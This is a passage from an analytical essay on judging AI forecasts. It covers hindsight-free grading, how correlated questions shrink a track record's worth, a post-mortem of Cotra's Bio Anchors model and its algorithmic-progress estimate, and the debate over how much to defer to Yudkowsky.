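3. **Judge the outcome.** A third model, or a person, marks each prediction true, false or not yet decided, and cites evidence. This judge doesn't see the difficulty rating.
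4. **Calculate the score.** A formula compares each prediction with the estimate from the second step.

Suppose the second model, using only material from 2015, gives OpenAI a 10% chance of having an enormous technical impact within ten years. The grader reads the comment about a publicity stunt as a 5% chance. OpenAI then succeeds, so the commenter's Brier score is 0.90 and the baseline's is 0.81. The commenter did slightly worse than the ordinary view of the time. Someone who had given OpenAI a 40% chance would score 0.36, far better than the baseline, despite thinking it would probably fail.

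Karpathy didn't test a procedure like this. Readers of his project suggested trying several parts of the procedure, including extracting only concrete predictions and hiding the names. The system in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* enforces a similar date limit, but it makes forecasts instead of grading them.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong, and researchers could test it on old questions from forecasting sites, which recorded the crowd's probability at the time. If the model's estimates are consistently higher than the crowd's for events that happened and lower for events that didn't, the model is probably using later knowledge. A very good forecaster would produce the same pattern, so researchers should also try the model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If its advantage over the crowd disappears there, its advantage on the old questions probably came from hindsight.

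## What a track record says about the next forecast

People usually grade old forecasts to decide whom to believe next. Any good record is partly skill and partly luck, and only the skill carries over to the next forecast. The more independent results a record contains, the less of it luck is likely to explain.

Suppose a forecaster has answered thirty questions about AI, and her Brier score is 0.08 better than the average forecaster's on the same questions. A standard way to estimate her lead on future questions is to multiply her past lead by m/(m + k), where m is the number of independent questions she has answered and k is the variance that luck adds to the score on one question, divided by the variance in skill between forecasters. If k is 10 and all thirty questions are independent, the multiplier is 30/40, so we should expect her to lead by about 0.06 on future questions.

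### Thirty questions that count as three

The graded forecasts showed that questions about AI are rarely independent. When language models improve quickly, a forecaster who expected slow progress gets many questions wrong for the same reason.

If each of n scores has the same variance, and the average correlation between pairs of scores is r, then the average of the n scores is as reliable as the average of

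m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent scores. With thirty questions and an average correlation of 0.3, m is 30/9.7, or about three. The forecaster's multiplier falls from 0.75 to 3.1/13.1, or 0.24, and her expected lead falls from 0.06 to 0.02.

Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps. Three hundred of them are worth 3.3 independent questions, and the limit for any number is 1/r, or 3.33. Adding variety helps much more. If the thirty questions fall into three unrelated groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 only within each group, they are worth about eight independent questions.

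The 0.3 is a hypothetical value. The formula assumes that every question counts equally and is equally noisy. r has to be the correlation between the scores being averaged, here the forecaster's lead on each question, because two questions about the same company can still have unrelated errors.

A record means even less if we noticed the forecaster only because she was right. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, we should expect about one to get all ten right. That person will look like a very skilled forecaster to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999.

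### From next year to the next decade

Someone who is good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores may be no better than others at forecasting AI in 2050. A forecast for next year depends mostly on recent trends and on what companies are about to release, while a forecast for 2050 depends on whether those trends will last and what might replace them.

Grades on short-range AI forecasts haven't helped much in choosing between long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100. In the survey for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

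There is little direct evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Most were too vague to grade, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no baseline to compare them with.

A 2023 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues used probabilities that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead in areas where specialists had no short-range advantage. This is some evidence that short-range skill in a subject is a good sign for longer-range forecasts. But the evidence comes from two subjects in which change is slow and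 rare, so it may not apply to AI.

With so few independent results, it helps to grade a forecaster's reasoning as well. Imagine somebody who predicted in 2015 that computers would write useful programs by 2023, because programmers would by then have written down all the rules of good code. The date was about right, but the reason was wrong, and a second forecast based on the same reason would probably fail. A forecast can also be wrong because of one bad number, even when most of the reasoning is good.

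### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as *Biological Anchors* or *Bio Anchors*, suits this kind of grading because she set out her inputs separately. She tried to estimate when someone could afford to train a human-level AI system.

1. She estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several biological reference points, or anchors. One was the computing capacity of a human brain, and another was all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each a weight and combined them.
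2. She projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, from the falling price of computing and the rising amount that companies would spend.
3. She projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.
4. She found when the affordable amount would reach the required amount.

*Effective compute* combines the second and third steps: it is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

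In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander thought the structure of Cotra's model had held up remarkably well. AI had improved largely because companies built giant data centres, as the model implied, and Cotra had been close on the price of computing and companies' willingness to pay for it. But most people who accept her assumptions now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

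To find out what went wrong, Alexander used a report card that John Crox published in 2025. It covered Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. That change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected with Epoch AI's estimates, which used data from 2020 to 2025.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Epoch AI's estimate |
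|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Part of the error in the top row arose because the model left out the fact that training runs were getting longer. The error about algorithms was much larger, accounting for about three-quarters of the total gap on a logarithmic scale. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

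In a simplified version of the model, the forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose human-level AI needs a trillion (10¹²) times more effective compute than was available in 2020, and effective compute grows steadily. The wait from 2020, in years, is then 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | about 2042 |
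| Only the algorithm figure corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | about 2033 |
| Both figures corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | about 2032 |

The real models spread probability over many possible requirements and allow for growth to slow later, but the simple version supports Alexander's view that correcting one number would have brought Cotra's date close to current expectations.

### How one number went wrong

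Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on programs that label photographs. By 2019, the best program could match AlexNet, a program from 2012, with about 44 times less computation. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

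She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI. She reasoned that researchers can aim directly at a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but not at a system nobody has built. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, though she said some readers would prefer to adjust the estimate the other way. Her adjustment lowered the growth estimate from about 1.7 to 1.3 times a year. Without it, the estimate would still have been far below 3.0, so most of the error came from the data.

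According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, but much more room for improvement remained at the frontier of AI.

Cotra's poor estimate of algorithmic progress is easy to excuse, because in 2020 Cotra knew of only one other paper that tried to measure it systematically, and that paper was mostly about other kinds of software. It's harder to excuse how little uncertainty the model included. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used single values for important quantities such as algorithmic progress when it should have used ranges. He thought this made the results overconfident. The model put the chance of AGI arriving as early as people now typically expect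 at under 10%.

A blogger called Nostalgebraist also noticed the weakness at the time. He mainly objected that the model depended on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, but that dependence hasn't turned out to be the problem. He mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers. He deserves some credit for this, though he used it to argue that people should trust the model less, not that AI would arrive sooner.

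### Has the model really failed?

The 2030 date from Crox's rerun is another forecast, and AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander checked the rerun against current expectations, which could also be wrong. We can grade the model's inputs for 2020 to 2025, but we can't yet call the date in the 2050s wrong.

A plausible new date also doesn't prove that Alexander found the right mistake. If the simplified model keeps the expected growth of 3.6 times a year but assumes that human-level AI needs only a million times more effective compute than in 2020, the wait falls to about 11 years, giving a date of about 2031. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a critical reply to Alexander, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimate of the requirement. Two people can therefore correct different parts of the same model and get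 similar dates. Epoch AI's data show that the growth rates were wrong, but nobody has comparable data on how much computation AGI needs.

The compute requirement has its own problems. Cotra estimated that the technology of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, Cotra's number could be about right only by luck. But a tenfold error in the requirement moves the simplified model's date by only one or two years, while an error in the growth rate gets larger every year. If effective compute grows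 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6, it is more than 200 times greater than expected after five years.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method itself was at fault. Multiplying several rough guesses works if each one is close. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, some of the errors cancel and the answer will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But if even one guess has no connection to reality, the answer won't either. The critic's favourite example is the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

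Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one would barely change the results. The critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes a 10% chance of the Second Coming and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with advanced technology. The two might cancel out, but a prime minister would still wonder about the rest of the forecast. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra could reasonably use as a very high estimate of what it takes to produce intelligence. But the critic is right that two extreme guesses don't become reliable just because they cancel out.

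They also disagree about whether AI changed in a way the model couldn't capture. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's report partly because he expected some new approach to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. The critic thinks it has, because recent systems gain much of their ability from *test-time compute*, the computation a system does while it works on an answer. GPT-5 needed only a few times more training computation than GPT-4, while earlier versions had each needed about a hundred times more than the one before. One reader replied that test-time compute soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace many further increases in training. Whoever is right, a model based on training computation left out one way AI improved.

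Some critics suspect that the report's conclusion came before its analysis. A commenter on the critic's post argues that any bureaucracy can commission a 169-page report and will tend to get one whose conclusion doesn't shock it. This suspicion is hard to test. Cotra had few studies to choose from, which counts against it, but she had some freedom in how to adjust them, and her adjustment made the forecast date later.

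The critic would ultimately judge a forecast by whether it was correct. That's a good rule for deciding whose dates to trust, and Cotra's date looks poor by it. But someone building the next model can keep most of her structure and replace the numbers, which they couldn't do with a bare date that happened to be closer.

The dispute matters because people may have acted on the forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy and the movement around it had badly mistaken expectations about AI, and that these expectations controlled funding and crowded out saner views. He used Cotra's estimate as his example and invited readers to prove him wrong.

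### How much to defer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to popularise the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as though this was almost certain. That year, Ben Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky's track record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people who weren't sure what to think shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

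He gave six examples of what he considered overconfidence.

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that machines able to build things atom by atom would arrive by 2010, and thought they would probably lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he apparently believed that his small team would build an AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make a sudden breakthrough, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement".
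- He treated his early arguments about the danger of AI as close to decisive, although Garfinkel saw important gaps in them.
- He relied on the argument that a capable AI would have to pursue consistent goals, which later critics said proved much less than he thought.
- He hadn't publicly taken these mistakes into account, as far as Garfinkel knew.

Only the predictions from 1999 and 2001 have clearly failed. Enormous training runs are strong evidence against the picture of a basement project. Hanson didn't foresee them either, though, and he had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. The other examples are mostly disagreements about arguments, so a reader who finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing won't see them as errors.

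Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked and said that a full review would give a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. But selected failures and selected successes don't show how often Yudkowsky was right. If somebody makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated, about ten will fail, so a list of six failures wouldn't show that they were overconfident. To judge Yudkowsky's record, we'd have to know how many predictions he made and how confident he was in each. His institute, for example, had described its dates for building AI as only a guess.

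Critics also objected that the examples were old. Yudkowsky has disavowed his work from before 2003, and one commenter compared the nanotechnology prediction to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age decide that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then start an organisation to prevent it. He also thought that the old prediction closely resembled the current one about AI. That resemblance is the best reason to count the old prediction. A disavowed prediction stays on the record, but the person is less likely to repeat the error if they have changed how they reason.

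The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but drew a different conclusion. He argued that most people with spotless records have them because they never made any big claims, and that anyone who breaks new ground will inevitably have a mixed record. He preferred to correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, perhaps by treating 90% as 45%, and then give the corrected views considerable weight. He thought the main benefit of listening to such a person is learning which ideas to take seriously.

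Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions. For example, a donor might have to choose between funding work on AI and funding work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing such a pandemic helps in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of them if the chance is 50%. Other commenters doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was as high as 99.99%, and one guessed about 95%. Pandemic work would still lose 95% of its value at that estimate. Ngo thought a donor should work out what each view recommends as a whole, then look for a compromise between them.

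Garfinkel pointed out that he and Ngo were partly answering different questions. Somebody can be the first to notice an important danger and still be a poor judge of its probability. Being early may even be a sign of overconfidence, since overconfident people commit themselves on less evidence. But pioneers have also had longer to think about the subject, and Garfinkel accepted that their views generally deserve some extra weight.

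He later conceded that his main claim needed more support than he had given it. He had read old documents out of interest in the field's history, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and picked the first examples that came to mind. He said he should have explained this, and should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or presented the post as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. The more modest claim is convincing. The examples are a good reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty just because he holds it, but they can't show that his judgment is no better than other specialists'.

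Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's date was too late, and since 2022 most people who follow the field have come to agree. Alexander gives him credit for reasoning that either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones. This should make us trust him somewhat more on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence that he is right about whether such AI would kill everyone, which is a separate claim with its own reasons.

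### Correcting for a known error

If a forecaster has been wrong in one direction, we can adjust their next forecast the other way. This works best if they have erred in that direction repeatedly, for unrelated reasons, on similar questions.

Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 90% chance each, and only six happened. Suppose also that a reader initially trusted her as much as if nine of ten earlier forecasts at 90% had come true. Combining the two sets gives 15 successes out of 20, so the reader should treat her next 90% as 75%. If the ten events had an average correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent events, and the reader should treat her next 90% as about 84%. In either case, treating it as 60%, her success rate on the ten events alone, would be an overcorrection.

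Readers may also correct an error a second time, after the forecaster has already fixed it. In 2020, Cotra's forecast implied a wait of about 33 years. If AGI arrives in 2030, the actual wait will have been ten years, so a reader might divide all her waits by 3.3. But by 2022 she had already moved her median to 2040, which was 18 years away. Dividing that shorter wait by 3.3 as well would move the date to the middle of 2027.

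A forecaster's errors may not all be in the same direction. For example, raising all of Cotra's 2025 forecasts would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened most of the benchmark forecasts.

Correcting the input that was wrong is usually safer than adjusting the conclusion directly. In Cotra's model, this means replacing her figure for algorithmic progress with the measured one and asking whether the new rate will last. In the simplified model, human-level AI arrives in about 2032 if effective compute keeps growing 10.7 times a year, but in about 2037 if growth slows to 3.6 times a year after 2025. We can't tell from the 2020 to 2025 data which date is closer.
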